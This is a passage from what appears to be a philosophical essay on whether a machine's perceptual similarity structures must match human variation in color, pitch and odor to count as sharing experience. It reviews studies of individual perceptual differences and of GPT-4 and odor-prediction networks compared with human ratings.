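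To measure U, researchers have to separate it from noise and from habits in answering. They can estimate noise by testing the same people again, but habits are harder to remove. If Ana calls every bluish purple "blue" because she likes simple answers, she will probably do so again next week, so a retest can't distinguish her habit from a stable difference in how colors look to her. To detect the habit, researchers need a second task in which she judges the same colors in another way. Few studies include both a retest and a second task. The studies below measured human perception, and their results were not proposed as a threshold for machines.

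### Color, one person at a time

Zimnicki and Rogers (2025), in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, asked people to compare 58 colors, three at a time. From each person's answers they built a three-dimensional map of the colors and used it to predict answers they had held back. A person's own map predicted the held-back answers better than other people's maps did, and better than CIELAB, a standard color space.

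This is good evidence that the differences are real. Everyone's map contains noise, so noise alone would not give a person's own map an advantage. But the held-back answers come from the same dataset as the rest, so the advantage could partly reflect Ana's habits of comparing or her state on the day. The abstract reports that the advantage is statistically significant (*p* < 0.0001), but not how large it is.

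The maps fell into two clusters, one in which the colors formed more distinct categories and one in which they blended more continuously. If that result holds up, it complicates the three-part model, which assumes that each person differs from the shared structure independently. People in the same cluster would differ from that structure in similar ways, and the average distance between people would mix small distances within clusters with larger ones between them.

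Michael Webster's laboratory at the University of Nevada, Reno, has measured how much people differ in how they see color with a task called hue scaling. In the largest of its studies discussed here, *Fundamentally different representations of color and motion revealed by individual differences* (Emery, Volbrecht and colleagues, 2023), 46 people saw 36 hues from all around the color circle, four times each. They described every hue as percentages of red, green, blue and yellow that added up to 100. The researchers converted each answer to an angle on a circle, with the four named colors 90 degrees apart. Red is at 0 degrees and blue at 90, so an even mixture of the two is at 45.

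One person's repeated answers for the same hue had a standard deviation of about 5 degrees. Different people's average answers had a standard deviation 2.8 times as large, or about 14 degrees. Averaging four answers reduces the noise to 2.5 degrees, and subtracting its variance leaves a standard deviation between people of √(14² − 2.5²), or 13.8 degrees. Two people picked at random would typically differ by about 20 degrees, which is more than a fifth of the way from red to yellow.

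This seems too high given the study's own reliability figures. If the stable spread were that large compared with the noise, repeated answers should correlate at almost 0.9, but Emery and colleagues report a retest correlation of 0.52, and 0.63 between two halves of the data. A few people with very unusual answers may explain the gap, because they can inflate a standard deviation but have much less effect on the rank correlations the researchers used. If only 52 percent of the variance between people is stable, the stable spread is closer to 10 degrees.

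The differences were also surprisingly local, in that people's answers were correlated only for hues that look quite similar. Someone who saw a lot of red in orange did not necessarily see a lot of it in purple, as would be expected if people varied mainly in how strongly they see red. A statistical analysis found nine separate sources of variation, each affecting a narrow range of hues, which together accounted for 76 percent of the variance.

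This fits well with Rosenthal's claim that two people can differ in their yellows and agree in their reds. It doesn't refute Lyre, who can reply that a local change in the structure still alters every color experience. But it is useful to anyone who wants to excuse a machine only for the kinds of distortion found in people. A machine that compressed the whole red–green dimension would have a distortion that apparently isn't found among people with ordinary color vision.

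*Comparison of two methods of hue scaling* (Matera, Emery and colleagues, 2020), an earlier study from the same laboratory, tested how much of the variation comes from the task. Twenty-eight people did the percentage task and an alternative in which they turned a compass needle to show how similar a hue was to red, green, blue and yellow. They did each task on two separate days.

In both tasks, answers varied about twice as much between people as they did when one person repeated the task, so the differences were not just noise. People disagreed with one another more when they used percentages than when they placed a needle, although each person was about equally consistent in both tasks. The percentages seem to have encouraged people to exaggerate the dominant color. For example, many described one hue as close to 100 percent blue, but their needle placements for it were more spread out.

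For most hues, a person's answers in the two tasks had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.8. The correlation was not significant for nine of the 36 hues, and eight of those lay between purple and blue. Noise probably doesn't explain this, because people answered about as consistently for most of these hues as for the others. Some of what looks like a stable difference in how people see purple may therefore be a difference in how they use percentages. Correcting for noise would not remove that difference, so a threshold based on the corrected figure would be too loose.

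### Matching colors without labels

Unsupervised alignment finds, without using labels, the pairing of items that makes the two sets of distances agree best. Of the 24 possible pairings of Ana and Ben's four colors, the correct one gives a total squared difference of 4 between their ratings. The next best, which swaps red and orange, gives 14. The alignment therefore pairs all four colors correctly, for a matching rate of 100 percent.

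With 93 colors, the number of pairings has 145 digits, so nobody can check them all. Kawakita and colleagues used a method called Gromov–Wasserstein optimal transport, which allows a color to be matched partly with one color and partly with another. It searches for the weights Γ that minimize

Σ (*D*ᵢⱼ − *D*′ₖₗ)² Γᵢₖ Γⱼₗ,

where *D*ᵢⱼ is the distance between colors *i* and *j* in one structure, *D*′ₖₗ is the distance between *k* and *l* in the other, and Γᵢₖ is the weight on matching *i* with *k*. The sum runs over every combination of *i*, *j*, *k* and *l*. The search can get stuck on a mediocre answer, so the researchers ran it 200 times with different settings and starting points and kept the result with the smallest mismatch. Only then did they look at the labels to see how many colors had found their counterparts.

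The researchers recruited 426 people with ordinary color vision and 257 who reported being color-blind, and checked those reports with an online test. Most of the color-blind participants probably had trouble with red and green. The researchers repeatedly drew two groups of 128 people and compared them. The matching rates in the table are averages over 20 draws, and the correlations come from one example of each comparison.

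| Groups compared | Correlation of matrices | Matching rate | Correct color among the top five matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both with ordinary color vision | 0.88 | 51% | 94% |
| Both color-blind | 0.91 | 57% | 95% |
| One of each | 0.66 | 3.8% | 11.7% |
| Chance | | 1.1% | 5.4% |

The two measures give different results for the mixed groups, whose matrices are fairly similar but whose colors hardly align. Kawakita and colleagues think the alignment probably failed because reddish and greenish colors lie close together for color-blind people and far apart for others. In their simulations, pairs of structures with correlations of about 0.7 had matching rates from almost perfect down to chance.

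Color-blind groups aligned with each other at least as well as the other groups did, even though color blindness varies in severity. This supports the earlier suspicion that color-blind people's differences from the majority's similarity structure are not independent of one another.

The 51 percent is roughly the best score this method could be expected to reach with these data. Both groups were random samples from the same pool of participants, so there was no systematic difference between them. The mismatches came from noise and from the chance of who ended up in which group. The figure is therefore closer to a noise ceiling than to a measure of how much people with ordinary color vision differ.

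We also can't use the group data to work out how individuals differ. Each person rated so few pairs that even a group of 128 supplied fewer than five ratings per pair on average. The researchers then fitted a map to all the ratings together, which smooths out some of the noise and some of the differences between people. Kawakita and colleagues acknowledge in a press release that they can't say anything about individual differences. They estimate that aligning individuals reliably would take more than 4,000 ratings from each person. At five seconds per rating, that would take over five and a half hours, and a retest would double the time.

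Even a full set of ratings might not be enough if the colors were badly chosen. If four colors sit at the corners of a perfect square, which fails Kleiner's test, one person's colors can be matched to another's in eight equally good ways, and only one is correct. *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (2026) argues that such symmetries come from the experiment's design, so researchers should deal with them before collecting any data. In a test on the internal activity of models, choosing the items differently cut severe alignment failures from 75 to 2 percent. A low matching rate between Ana and Ben could also come from the choice of colors, even if they see those colors in much the same way.

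Researchers have started to plan comparisons between individuals. *Principal bundle geometry of qualia* sets out a two-stage protocol for comparing two people. The protocol requires their whole structures to align "very well" before anyone concludes that they are equivalent, but it leaves open how close the alignment must be.

### Children's color judgments

The study of children by Moriguchi and colleagues used only nine colors, which make 36 pairs, few enough for one person to rate them all. According to Kyoto University, the participants were Japanese children aged 3 to 12, Chinese children aged 6 to 8, and Japanese adults. They rated the pairs on a four-point scale, some online and some in person, using a computer or a touch screen. The children's similarity structures matched the adults', and the structures were similar in the two countries. Whether participants were tested online or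 in person made little difference.

These comparisons are between groups, though, and two groups can have the same average structure even if the people within each differ a lot. The small changes with age are also doubtful because, as Bosten and Franklin noted, random answers on a short scale make similar colors seem less similar. Adding more children of the same age would not remove that distortion, so a correction has to account for how often each age group answers at random.

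### Pitch and the octave

People seem to differ in something more basic for pitch, the shape of the similarity structure. Two notes are an octave apart when one has twice the frequency of the other, as with middle C and the next C up. For a listener who judged pitch only by height, the notes would form a line, with middle C nearer to the G above it than to the next C. Many listeners also hear notes an octave apart as alike, so their structure is closer to a spiral staircase, on which each C lies directly above the last.

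In *Quantification of the hierarchy of tonal functions within a diatonic context* (1979), Carol Krumhansl and Roger Shepard played people a C major scale followed by a test tone and asked how well the tone completed the scale. Less musical listeners relied more on how far the tone was in pitch from the notes they had just heard, while more musical listeners relied more on the similarity between tones an octave apart and on the tone's role in the key.

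In *Universal and Non-universal Features of Musical Pitch Perception Revealed by Singing* (2019), Nori Jacoby and colleagues asked Americans and the Tsimane', who live in the Bolivian Amazon in relative isolation from Western music, to sing back short sequences of tones. Many of the tones were too high or too low to sing. The Americans tended to answer with notes a whole number of octaves from those they heard, and musicians did so more than non-musicians. The Tsimane' did not, although they approximately reproduced the intervals between the tones.

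Singing avoids the problem of rating scales, but it could reflect habit, since Americans may have learned to move a tune by an octave when it is out of range. However, the Americans who matched octaves more closely when singing also tended to rate notes an octave apart as more similar, so the singing task probably reflects something about how the notes sound to people.

Neither study provides a noise-corrected distance between individuals. Both compare groups, and they focus on one feature of the structure rather than the distances among all the notes. A single distance might also summarize the results poorly, because someone who hears no similarity across the octave lacks a dimension that a musician has. Fodor and Lepore thought no measure of similarity could handle that kind of difference. Training can also presumably strengthen octave similarity, so the part of a person's pitch structure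 treated as stable may change while they are taking music lessons.

### Odor

Differences between people are easiest to notice in odor. In a brain-imaging study described by Medical Xpress (2023), one person rated the molecule 2-methyl-1-butanol as sweaty and decayed, while another found it pleasant and floral. Each odor came up 27 to 30 times, but participants rated only one of 18 qualities each time, so each quality got only one or two ratings for each odor. These ratings therefore give little information about whether the same people would give the same answers again.

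We would expect people to disagree more about odor than about color, because most people have the same three types of cone in their eyes, whereas the nose has about 400 types of receptor and people differ in which ones work. The best-known attempt to measure this disagreement is *Individual olfactory perception reveals meaningful nonolfactory genetic information* (Secundo, Snitz and colleagues, 2015), in which 89 people rated 28 odors on 54 descriptions, such as "lemony" or "masculine". The same laboratory's patent application, *Method And System For Determining Olfactory Perception Signature* (Sobel, Secundo and colleagues, 2019), describes the experiments in detail.

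The researchers did not ask people to rate similarity directly, because 28 odors make 378 pairs and nobody wants to sniff 756 samples. Instead, they calculated the distance between two odors as

√(Σ(*P*ᵢ − *Q*ᵢ)² / *n*),

where *P*ᵢ and *Q*ᵢ are one person's ratings of the two odors on description *i*, and *n* is the number of descriptions. The 378 distances are that person's "olfactory fingerprint", which is a dissimilarity matrix written as a list.

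This design removes the effect of some answering habits. The patent application gives the example of John, who grew up with real coconuts, and Jane, who knows coconut only from chocolate bars. John rates three odors as 47, 49 and 4 percent like coconut, and Jane rates them 21, 19 and 100. Their ratings disagree sharply, but the distances between pairs of odors are 2, 43 and 45 for John and 2, 79 and 81 for Jane, which correlate almost perfectly. The researchers also stretched each person's answers to fill the range from 0 to 100, which corrects for people who avoid the ends of the scale. It doesn't correct for some people bunching their answers in the middle and others at the extremes.

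To see whether the fingerprints were stable, the laboratory retested 23 people 10 to 30 days later. Each person's two fingerprints correlated at 0.58 on average, compared with 0.31 between different people. The researchers don't correct the correlation between people for noise, but dividing 0.31 by 0.58 gives a corrected value of 0.53. In the three-part model, the shared part C is 0.31, the personal part U is 0.27, and the noise E is 0.42. Almost half of what is stable in a person's odor structure is therefore peculiar to that person.

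The corrected figure depends on how we estimate the noise. The researchers also made two fingerprints from a single session, each from a random half of the descriptions. These correlated at 0.75 within a person and 0.25 between people, so the corrected figure would be only 0.33. But if Ana had a slight cold that day, or one sample had faded, both halves would be affected and the effect would be counted as a stable trait of hers. The retest is the better guide to stable differences, though with only 23 people its figure of 0.53 is not very precise.

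Neuroscience News' *Olfactory Fingerprint Points to Personal Sense of Smell* emphasizes the researchers' extrapolation that 34 odors would be enough to identify any of the seven billion people then alive. But small differences can be enough to identify someone, as they are with faces, which all have much the same layout. The 0.53 figure is therefore more informative for setting a threshold than the number of people who could be identified.

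### Noise from one sniff to the next

A much larger study gives a similar result for how strong odors seem. Keller, Hempstead and colleagues (2012), in *An olfactory demography of a diverse metropolitan population*, had 391 New Yorkers rate 66 odors at two concentrations, on two visits about a week apart. The typical correlation for intensity was 0.66 between one person's two visits and 0.36 between two people, or 0.55 between two people after correcting for noise. People rated single odors, not similarities between them, so the closeness to 0.53 may be partly luck. The study also left out the 21 people with the weakest sense of smell, which probably made the group look a little more uniform.

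Keller and colleagues found that people agreed with themselves much better than with others when rating odors. But they note that earlier work found as much variation within one person as between people. If that were true of all odor ratings, a disagreement between Ana and Ben on a single occasion would be almost no evidence that they differ. The earlier work is still a good reason to distrust any estimate of the spread between people that comes from one session.

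They also tested how quickly the noise arises by having 56 people rate 15 samples twice on each of four visits, spread over more than a year. On average, a person's ratings changed as much in 30 minutes as in over a year. Hormones, colds and day-long moods therefore seem to matter less than what happens from one sniff to the next.

The researchers suggest two causes: changes in the signal that reaches the nose and shifts in attention. If less of the odor reached Ana's nose the second time, removing the difference is right. A lapse of attention is more like her tiredness in the earlier color example, because the odor may really have seemed weaker to her.

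Genetics can help separate differences in perception from differences in answering habits. The most variable odor in the study was androstenone, a steroid found in human body secretions. Differences in the gene for one odor receptor explained almost 40 percent of the variation in how intense people found the stronger sample. A receptor in the nose is unlikely to affect how someone uses a seven-point scale, so at least this much of the variation is probably in perception.

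### How much of odor pleasantness is personal

People agree more about whether an odor is pleasant. In the New York study, the typical correlation between two people was 0.68. Correcting for noise can only raise that number, but we can't calculate the exact corrected figure because Keller and colleagues don't report a retest correlation for pleasantness. If the reliability were 0.80, for example, the corrected correlation would be 0.85.

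Another estimate gives individual differences a larger role. *Human pairs show collective benefit in olfactory perception despite individual differences* (Yavuz, Sayahpour and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that the molecule explains about 41 percent of the variance in pleasantness, individual differences 54 percent and culture 6 percent. In the three-part model, a correlation of 0.68 between people means that 68 percent of the variance is shared, well above the 41 percent attributed to the molecule here.

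The choice of odors can explain some of this gap. Keller and colleagues' set ran from vanilla to rancid butter and sweaty socks, and almost everybody prefers vanilla. A set of floral odors would produce less agreement, since people disagreed most about how pleasant those were. The 54 percent is whatever the molecule and the culture leave unexplained, so it may also include noise. Unless the same people rate the same odors again, stable preferences can't be distinguished from careless answers.

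The same problem affects the largest recent study of odor structures. Drnovsek, Abraham and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic and geographical determinants of human olfactory perception*, collected ratings from 909 people in 16 regions of the world and calculated fingerprints using Secundo and colleagues' method, among others. Region explained 8.2 percent of the variance in these fingerprints, age 0.5 percent and gender 0.3 percent. The researchers conclude that odor perception appears quite similar worldwide.

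"Similar worldwide" is a fair conclusion about regions, but it doesn't mean that any two people perceive odors similarly. The other 91 percent of the variance lies between people of the same region, age and gender, and it includes both U and E. Similarity across regions is therefore not a reason to set a strict threshold.

Some seemingly fixed differences between people may also depend on what they have smelled before. *Odour preferences of children and adults across four diverse cultures* compared Hadza, Pakistani, Dani and Scottish participants and found that familiarity explained 13.5 percent of the variance in pleasantness. The link was stronger in some cultures than in others. Familiarity may make people like an odor more, but people may also seek out odors they already like. If exposure does change how much people like an odor, the differences between them could be stable over a month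 and still shift over a decade.

### Comparing the senses

The odor studies give correlations between people, while the best individual data on color are in degrees. A rough calculation converts the degrees to correlations. It spaces 36 hues evenly around a circle, shifts each one at random for each person, and uses the straight-line distance between two hues as their dissimilarity. If the shifts have a standard deviation of 13.8 degrees, the higher estimate of the stable spread, two people's dissimilarity matrices correlate at about 0.87. With the lower estimate of 10 degrees, they correlate at about 0.92.

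| Measure | Two people | Same person retested | Corrected for noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hue similarities (calculated from hue scaling) | | | 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Odor similarities | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Odor intensity | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Odor pleasantness | 0.68 | not reported | at least 0.68 |
| Pitch similarities | not available | not available | not available |

The figure for color is the least direct. It leaves out lightness and saturation, treats the shifts of neighboring hues as independent, and includes any variation that comes from people's habits with percentages. The tasks, participants and range of items also differ between senses. A fair comparison would test the same people twice on each sense, with the same kind of task. Still, the gap between color and odor is so wide that I would be surprised if better data reversed it.

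A threshold taken from the human spread would therefore be much looser for odor than for color. Under the three-part model, a machine passes the corrected test if its deviation is no larger than U. That allows a deviation with 87 percent as much variance as the structure people share for odor, but only 9 to 15 percent for color. Pitch can't be placed on this scale yet.

Someone who takes the first view could accept this and use a separate threshold for each sense, since a machine would still only have to match us as closely as another person does. But the rule was appealing because we assumed that Ana and Ben share an experience despite small differences in structure. That assumption is plausible for red, but much less so for 2-methyl-1-butanol if one of them smells sweat and the other flowers. The rule is most lenient for smell, where we have the least reason to think that people share experiences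 at all.

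## Which people the machine is compared with, and whether singly or as an average

Even for a single sense, a threshold depends on whose judgments it comes from. Researchers can compare a machine with one person at a time or with the average of many, and they can include color-blind people or leave them out. These choices can change whether the same machine passes. The studies below measure how well machines predict people's judgments, and none proposes a threshold for experience.

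### Matching the average nose

*A Principal Odor Map Unifies Diverse Tasks in Human Olfactory Perception* (Lee, Mayhew and colleagues, 2022) describes a neural network that predicts how a molecule smells from its chemical structure alone. The network was trained on about 5,000 molecules that two fragrance databases label with words such as "creamy" and "grassy". To test it, the researchers had at least 15 trained panelists smell 400 new molecules, twice each, and rate how well 55 words described them. They dropped samples that were too weak or probably contaminated, which left 320 molecules. For 53 percent of these, the network's description was closer to the panel's average than the median panelist's was. For an older kind of model, the figure was 41 percent. In the version published in *Science* in 2023, the researchers conclude that the network is as reliable as a person at describing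 odors.

The 53 percent is about 170 molecules. A network exactly as good as the median panelist would win on about 160, and chance could easily produce a difference of ten. So the network matched the average about as well as a typical panelist did.

That doesn't make the network as close to each panelist as the panelists are to one another. A panelist's ratings contain noise, and averaging two of them removes only half of that noise, while the network gives the same answer every time. In the three-part model of a noise ceiling, the network ties with a panelist when its own deviation equals the panelist's personal part plus half the noise. Secundo and colleagues' retest figures for odor (0.31 shared, 0.27 personal and 0.42 noise) come from a different task, but they show the rough scale. With those figures, the network could deviate by 0.48 and still tie, while people deviate by only 0.27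 once noise is excluded. After correction for noise, the network would correlate with each person at 0.46, and people would correlate with one another at 0.53.

An average can also describe an experience that nobody has. Suppose half of a panel rates the smell of 2-methyl-1-butanol 10 for "sweaty" and 0 for "floral", "fruity" and "woody", while the other half rates it 10 for "floral" and 0 for the rest. The average is 5 for "sweaty" and 5 for "floral". A machine that predicts this average correlates with every panelist at 0.58, while panelists from different halves correlate at −0.33. The machine therefore predicts each half's ratings better than the other half does, although no panelist smells a mixture of sweat and flowers.

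In the real data, panelists typically chose about three words for an odor, but different panelists chose different words, so their average covers more words than one person uses. The network also spreads its predictions over many words. This gave it an unfair advantage at first, since even its shuffled predictions scored above zero. The researchers removed that advantage by subtracting each panelist's average rating for each word from that panelist's ratings, and did the same for the network.

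The researchers trained 26 candidates on reference smells for all 55 words and invited 18 to join the panel, partly because their ratings on two occasions correlated above 0.35. A less consistent panel would probably have been easier for the network to beat. The network was within the panelists' range for every word except "musk". Panelists also agreed poorly about musk, and the researchers suggest that genetic differences may be partly responsible. If so, the average rating for musk is a poor guide to what any one person smells.

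### GPT-4 and the average listener

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) asked OpenAI's GPT-4 and two older models to rate the similarity of pairs of colors, tones, tastes and other stimuli. The models received only text, such as a color's hex code (the six characters that specify it on a web page) or a tone's frequency. Each prompt also included three human ratings as examples. For each pair, the researchers averaged ten ratings from a model and compared that average with the human average.

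GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.92 for pitch and 0.57 for spoken consonants. The researchers measured how well people agree with each other by splitting the participants into halves and correlating the two halves' ratings, which gave 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants. They concluded that GPT-4 performed on par with people.

But each half includes only half of the participants, so its average is noisier than the full average that GPT-4 was compared with. A standard formula, 2*r*/(1 + *r*), converts the correlation between halves into the reliability of the full average, which is 0.95 for pitch and 0.63 for consonants. The best possible model would score the square root of that reliability, or 0.97 for pitch and 0.79 for consonants. If the published correlations already include this correction, the best possible scores are 0.95 and 0.68. GPT-4 scores lower in either case,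 especially on consonants, where it seemed to beat people by the widest margin.

We also learn little about individual listeners from these scores. If we assume, for illustration, that each half averaged ten ratings per pair, the correlation of 0.46 between halves would correspond to only 0.08 between two single ratings, and GPT-4 would correlate with a single rating at about 0.20. It would predict a listener better than another listener does, but it would still leave nearly all the variation in that listener's ratings unexplained. Without a retest, we can't tell whether that unexplained variation is noise or reflects the listener's own way of hearing consonants. Marjieh and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only population averages, and they leave individual differences to later work.

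### Different verdicts from one set of ratings

Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings*, judged GPT-4 less favorably. They asked models how strongly each of 3,611 English words evokes vision, hearing, touch, smell, taste and sensations inside the body. For example, the newer GPT-4o rated "teatime" 2.9 out of 5 for touch, while people gave it 1.3 on average. The study is a useful example because it reports several comparisons with the same people, although its ratings are not similarity structures.

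The researchers measured the distance between a model's ratings of a word and the average human ratings, where 0 means that the six ratings have the same proportions. The average distance was 0.053 for GPT-4 and 0.062 for GPT-4o. They also repeatedly split the human ratings into two groups of ten, whose averages were 0.037 apart. By this standard, both models are farther from people than people are from one another. The method slightly favored the models, because they were compared with the average of all the raters, which is less noisy than an average of ten.

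The verdict probably changes if we compare single raters. If their ratings scatter independently, two raters should be about ten times as far apart as two groups of ten, or 0.37, while GPT-4 should be about 0.23 from a single rater. These estimates are rough, because the distance measure is not exactly proportional to the amount of scatter, but the gap is large. GPT-4 would then be closer to a rater than another rater is, mainly because its averaged ratings contain less noise.

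| Comparison | GPT-4 | People |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance between averages | 0.053 | 0.037 |
| Distance from a single rater (rough estimate) | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Words within the range of human variation | 83% | 95% |

For the last row, Lee, Park and colleagues counted a word as accurate unless GPT-4's distance was larger than 95 percent of the distances between human groups. People would score 95 percent by this definition. GPT-4 scored lower overall but was within the human range for most words.

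The result also differs between the senses. GPT-4's ratings for smell correlated with people's at 0.57, compared with 0.56 between the human groups, and for taste both figures were 0.47. For touch and hearing, GPT-4's ratings agreed less with people's than people's ratings agreed with one another. People agreed least about smell and taste, so their ratings for those senses were the easiest to match.

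### Color-blind people and a color formula

All these comparisons treat people as one population. In *Comparing Color Similarity Structures between Humans and LLMs via Unsupervised Alignment* (2023), Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues instead compared separate groups. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the hex codes of 93 colors and asked each model to rate the dissimilarity of all 4,278 pairs five times. They published the results in 2024 as *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*.

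The researchers also tested two formulas that calculate the difference between two colors. The RGB formula uses the amounts of red, green and blue light that a screen mixes to make each color. The LAB formula is a standard estimate of how different two colors look to people. The table shows how closely each structure matched that of people with ordinary color vision.

| Compared with people with ordinary color vision | Correlation | Matching rate | Colors matched |
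| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% | 85 |
| LAB formula | 0.71 | 4.3% | 4 |
| Color-blind people | at most 0.67 | 7.5% | 7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% | 11 |
| RGB formula | 0.60 | 5.4% | 5 |

GPT-4 and the LAB formula have similar correlations, but unsupervised alignment separates them clearly. *Constructive Approach to Bidirectional Influence between Qualia Structure and Language Emergence* (2024) lists the reason for GPT-4's success as an open question. Training on images may not explain it. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments* (2024), the published version of Marjieh and colleagues' study, reports that GPT-4's similarity ratings matched people's closely whether or not it received images.

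The same laboratory's study of people alone gives a standard for judging GPT-4. Groups with ordinary color vision correlated with one another at 0.88 and had an average matching rate of 51 percent. GPT-4's correlation with people falls short of that standard, while its matching rate of 91 percent easily exceeds it. However, noise lowered the human groups' matching rate, so GPT-4's higher rate doesn't show that it is closer to people than they are to one another.

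No correlation threshold can include the color-blind people and exclude the LAB formula, because including them requires a threshold of at most 0.67 and the formula scores 0.71. A threshold of 0.75 excludes the formula and admits GPT-4, which worked from hex codes, but it also excludes color-blind people, who plainly see colors. Color-blind people did have higher matching rates than the formulas, with seven colors matched against four and five, but a difference of two or three colors is a weak basis for a threshold. In the laboratory's study of people alone, the average matching rate between color-blind people and others was only 3.8 percent, below the LAB formula's score here.

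Defenders of a threshold have a good reply to each side of the dilemma. They can say that excluding color-blind people implies only that their color experiences differ in character from those of people with ordinary color vision, which is probably true. They can also say that admitting a formula does no harm, because the threshold concerns only what the formula's experience would be like if it had any.

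Using both replies together is harder. If the threshold excludes color-blind people, it describes ordinary color vision, and a machine that fails could still resemble many people. If the threshold includes them, it allows such large differences that when a machine passes, we still know little about what its reds and greens would look like.

*Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) introduces a measure that separates agreement with human color structure from agreement with an ordinary color-distance formula. A test that counted only the first kind of agreement should exclude a machine that merely calculates LAB distances. But it would still exclude color-blind people, and it could penalize a machine for agreeing with people on the comparisons that the formula gets right.

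### Who looks typical depends on the task

Color-blind people look much more typical when researchers ask which emotions they associate with colors. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* reports that their associations correlated with other people's at 0.82 for color words and 0.80 for color patches. Purple was the exception, with correlations below 0.1.

*Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?* (Neuroscience News) describes a study in which color-blind and color-seeing adults had very similar associations between colors and abstract concepts or unfamiliar words. GPT's associations were consistent but differed considerably from those of both groups. Stanford University's *Does AI interpret colors like we do?* (2025) identifies the model as GPT-3.5. A threshold based on these associations would include color-blind people and exclude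 the model. The order was reversed in the similarity ratings, where GPT-4 was closer to people with ordinary color vision than color-blind people were.

Similarity ratings are probably better evidence of how colors look than associations with emotions are. The two groups' emotional associations were about as similar for color words as for color patches, so people may have learned many of them from language and culture. But similarity ratings can also come from language. Marjieh and colleagues point to research suggesting that people blind from birth can have a rich understanding of color. Someone blind from birth who rated color words much as sighted people do could pass a test of color similarity without ever having seen a color.

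The choice of culture also matters, for example in comparisons of pitch. The GPT models rated tones an octave apart as unusually similar, as Western listeners do. The Tsimane', who did not favor octaves when they sang back tones, might make a very different reference group. A machine that compared tones only by height could fail against Americans but do better against the Tsimane', who also hear pitch.

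### What newer models show

GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer models are not closer to people on every measure. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) found that GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-v3 all matched people's ratings of word meanings better than GPT-3.5 did. Larger models tended to be closer, but size explained only 16 percent of the variation in similarity. The paper also compared the models with individual raters, which few other studies do, although word meanings are fairly different from sensory experience. In Lee, Park and colleagues' study, GPT-4o did slightly worse than GPT-4, even though it can process sound and video as well as text and images.

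Smell remains harder for models. In *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models*, Makri, Minsky and colleagues (2026) gave 21 model configurations from several companies 1,010 questions about odors, and the best answered 64.4 percent correctly. Models did about seven percentage points better when given a compound's name instead of a code for its structure, so they seem to rely on what people have written about the compound. The benchmark also uses an average person as its standard. For questions about which of two odors is more pleasant, the correct answer is the one with the higher average rating, and the researchers used only pairs whose averages differed by at least 10 points out of 100. Someone who dislikes a popular odor could get such a question wrong even when reporting their own experience accurately.

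Specialized odor models have come to resemble one another. *Grounding olfactory perception in language* reports that a newer model's internal map of odors predicts the map from Lee, Mayhew and colleagues' network with a correlation of 0.85. This suggests that the models reflect real regularities in how people describe odors, but it doesn't measure how well any of them matches one person's perception of odors.

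*Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues* (2026) tested how 162 models that link images and text assign colors to 100 words. It counted a model as perfectly aligned if most of its errors were no larger than a baseline taken from people's memory of colors. Some models came fairly close to this standard, but in every model family a substantial share of errors exceeded the baseline.

*Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (Singh and Chopra, 2026) examines the internal activity of four open models as they process descriptions of colors, tones, tastes and emotions. In the intermediate layers, the colors formed a circle much like the human color wheel, and the tones formed a smooth arc from low to high. Both patterns weakened in later layers. The human data were again averages. Singh and Chopra warn that a similar geometry is not evidence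 of human-like perception.

*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) reached the more negative conclusion that the models it tested learn how languages name colors and not how colors look. The study gave six open models thousands of color descriptions in several languages and compared the models' internal geometry with LAB distances. For most descriptions, the match was weak, peaked in the early layers and fell by about 80 percent before the output. Descriptions with a basic color word, such as "bright red", matched three to four times as well as descriptions without one, such as "dull teal".

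That conclusion may be right, but it compares the machine with a formula rather than with people. Loyola and colleagues say they use LAB as a stand-in for human similarity, but in Kawakita and colleagues' data, LAB matched only four of 93 colors with people's. A machine could therefore be far from LAB because it is unlike people, or because it resembles them in ways that LAB misses. Researchers would have to compare the same layers with human ratings to find out which.

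These studies also make it less clear what counts as the machine's similarity structure. A model has a different geometry in each layer, and in Loyola and colleagues' results the geometry also varied with the language of the description. Similarly, when Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name colors in Russian, it divided light blue from dark blue, as Russian speakers do. A researcher who is free to choose the layer, the language and the group of people has many chances to find a match.

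### Choosing a rule

The simplest rule is to let a machine pass if it is as close to the average as a typical person is. Lee, Mayhew and colleagues defend using the average because individuals vary, while group ratings of odor stay stable when repeated. Their panel's average ratings correlated at 0.80 between the two rounds. This is a good reason for a perfume maker to use the average to predict how customers will describe a scent. But it is the wrong target for experience, because nobody experiences the average, and the machine that predicts a mixture of sweat and flowers would still pass with a perfect score.

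Another rule, which Feather and colleagues use for brain models, compares the machine's distance from individuals with the distance between a typical pair of people. This at least refers to real people, but the result depends on how common each kind of person is. If the correlations between groups in the color study also held between individuals, two people with ordinary color vision would correlate at 0.88, two color-blind people at 0.91, and a mixed pair at 0.66.

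If one person in 20 is color-blind, the average pair of people correlates at 0.86. With that average as the threshold, a color-blind person fails, correlating with others at only 0.67 on average. If half the population were color-blind, the average pair would correlate at about 0.78. Color-blind people would then pass and people with ordinary color vision would narrowly fail, although each group's experiences would be the same in both populations.

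The machine's result would also change with the number of color-blind people, even if the machine and its resemblance to each person stayed the same. This would be so even if, as a defender could say, "typical" always depends on a population and the rule is meant only for machines. The machine that mixes sweat and flowers would pass this test too, since it is closer to each panelist than panelists from opposite halves are to one another.

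Comparing the machine with the nearest person avoids both problems. A color-blind person only has to be close to another color-blind person, and the sweat-and-flowers machine fails because everyone on the panel is much closer to some other person than the machine is to anyone. This rule also fits the question best, because a machine that shared Ana's experience of red would share a human experience, however unusual Ana was.

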